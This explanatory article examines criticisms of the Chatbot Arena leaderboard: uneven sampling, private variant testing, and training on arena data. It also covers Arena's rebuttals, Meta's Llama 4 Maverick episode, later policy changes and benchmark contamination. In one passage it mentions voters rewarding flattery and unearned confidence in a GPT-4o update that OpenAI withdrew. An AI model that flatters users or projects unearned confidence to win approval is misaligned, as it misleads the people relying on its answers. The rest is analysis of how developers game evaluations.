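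They also found that Arena showed some models much more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Appearing more often gives a developer more of the public's prompts, though it does not in itself raise a model's rating. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. Private variants also bring in data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

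People repeat prompts, so a developer who has one month's prompts already has some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next month. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

The researchers also objected that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings when the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have a rating based mostly on other languages. Open models were slightly more exposed to this problem, since 88% to 89% of them had almost stopped appearing, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

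To test whether arena data helps a developer, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
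| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the MMLU exam fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, where the model learns the peculiarities of the test instead of improving in general. However, a model can get better at everyday requests without learning more exam facts. Scoring the three versions on everyday requests from another source would have been a better test. The arena examples may also have contained better answers than the ones they replaced.

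### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings point by point, and the evidence settles some of the disputes.

**The gain from private testing.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for how much testing many variants could add to a score. One passage about its simulation gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected to the 100-point claim. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, it argued that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants differed, and that finding a truly better variant is part of a ranking's purpose. Arena's own simulation, with identical variants and real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The method behind the first table above gives about 12 points if a quarter of the votes are ties, so Arena's figure is credible,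 but a gain of 100 points from luck alone is not. Arena was still wrong to call the effect minimal, because 11 points was more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

**Identical models with different scores.** The researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each, overlapped. The difference is ordinary noise, but it still supports the researchers' argument, because a developer who could publish either score would choose 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance explains less easily.

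Arena's response weakens the claim that it reserved private testing for a favoured few. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. However, Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, so smaller developers may not have known they could. The number of tests was unequal, but the evidence doesn't show whether Arena favoured large companies or those companies asked more often.

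Arena said open models made up 40.9% of its data, not 8.8% as the researchers had reported. The figures differ mainly because the 8.8% covers only models whose developers released everything needed to study them. Adding the researchers' 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

**Training on arena data.** Arena correctly pointed out that the doubled win rate came from a judge model on Arena-Hard's 500 fixed prompts, with no human votes, so the experiment cannot show how many places a developer would gain on Arena. The researchers had relied on Arena-Hard because it agrees closely with Arena's ranking, but that agreement among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts.

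**Unequal sampling.** Arena said that it favoured the best models whoever made them, and that large laboratories simply had more of them.

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what a ranking is for. LMArena's operators said, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defence is good when voters reward helpful answers, but poor when they reward flattery or an unearned air of confidence, as users did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

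### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of tuning for votes came just before the paper, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta wrote in its announcement, reproduced in the software developer Willison's *llama 4*, that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks and that an "experimental chat version" had an Arena rating of 1,417. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

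The Maverick that people could download was a different version from the one on Arena, and users soon noticed that it lacked the Arena version's lively, emoji-filled style. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, in which it wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews.

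LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had described the version as "optimized for conversationality", and it told reporters that it often experimented with different variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental".

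Luck can explain only a small part of the experimental version's success. If 27 equally good variants received 3,000 votes each, the top scorer would rate about 13 points too high by chance, and luck would not change how a model writes. Style control would remove some of the advantage from length and formatting, but collecting new votes would not, because new voters would see the same style and could like it just as much.

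Maverick's benchmark scores and Arena rating at launch came from different models, though they seemed to confirm each other. The released version ranked ahead of GPT-4o on Meta's benchmarks but behind it in Arena votes, although GPT-4o had several versions and the two comparisons may not have used the same one.

### What Arena changed, and who pays for it

In May 2025, a month after the paper, LMArena published a new policy stating that every developer could test multiple variants and promising a public list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the chosen model's score would be provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. In September, LMArena extended this rule to any model that had been tested unnamed, marking its score "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the released version. In July, it had also tightened its limit on repeated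 prompts, a filter that discards about 10% of votes.

Arena's April 2026 policy closes the loophole Meta used. A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the list if they differ. But Arena rejected the researchers' most important recommendations: to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased variant during testing, and Arena still sends the results only to them. Arena also shares the conversations from these tests with the developer to help improve the model. The changes therefore reduce the effect of luck but do little to limit tuning.

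People can also manipulate votes by recognizing a model and voting for it repeatedly. Arena tries to prevent this with bot detection, daily limits per network address, and filters for abnormal voting patterns and for prompts that ask models to identify themselves.

Arena's money comes from investors and from the companies it evaluates. It began as a university project and became a company in April 2025. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that it raised $150 million in January 2026, partly to pay for running the models it evaluates for customers such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The Next Web (2026) reported total funding of $250 million at that point. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further $200 million round in October, when annualized revenue had more than tripled since January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised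 a $200 Million Series B* (2026)). Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied, though the funding is not evidence that paying customers receive better ranks. It also has a reason to protect its reputation, since developers would gain little from a ranking that nobody trusted.

### Leaked questions and tuning for benchmarks

Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This can happen without any intention to cheat. If a model has memorized the answers to a share L of the questions and would otherwise get a share p right, its score is

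p + L × (1 − p).

Suppose model A answers 62% of unfamiliar questions correctly and model B 60%, but B has memorized a tenth of the benchmark. B then scores 64% and passes A, although A is better on questions neither has seen. Memorizing the same share helps weaker models more. A model that would have scored 30% gains 7 points, while B gains 4.

Tuning can raise a benchmark score without any leaked answers. A developer can train on many problems of the same type, or learn what kind of answer a judge model prefers. The experiment with arena data is stronger evidence about this than about human votes, because Arena-Hard is a benchmark with a judge model. The model's win rate rose by 26 percentage points after one short round of training, and the researchers had not tried to find the best mixture of examples. A buyer who saw only the Arena-Hard result might expect a large improvement in everything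 the model did, but the MMLU scores show no sign of one.

Competition can therefore create a gap between the rankings by distorting either one. If a benchmark places model B above model A but arena voters prefer A, B's developer may have trained on the benchmark's questions, or A's developer may have tuned A's style for voters. New questions of the same kind would lower B's score if it had memorized the old ones. Having people vote on answers rewritten in a common style would reduce A's lead if it came from formatting. If B's score and A's lead both held, neither explanation would account for the gap.
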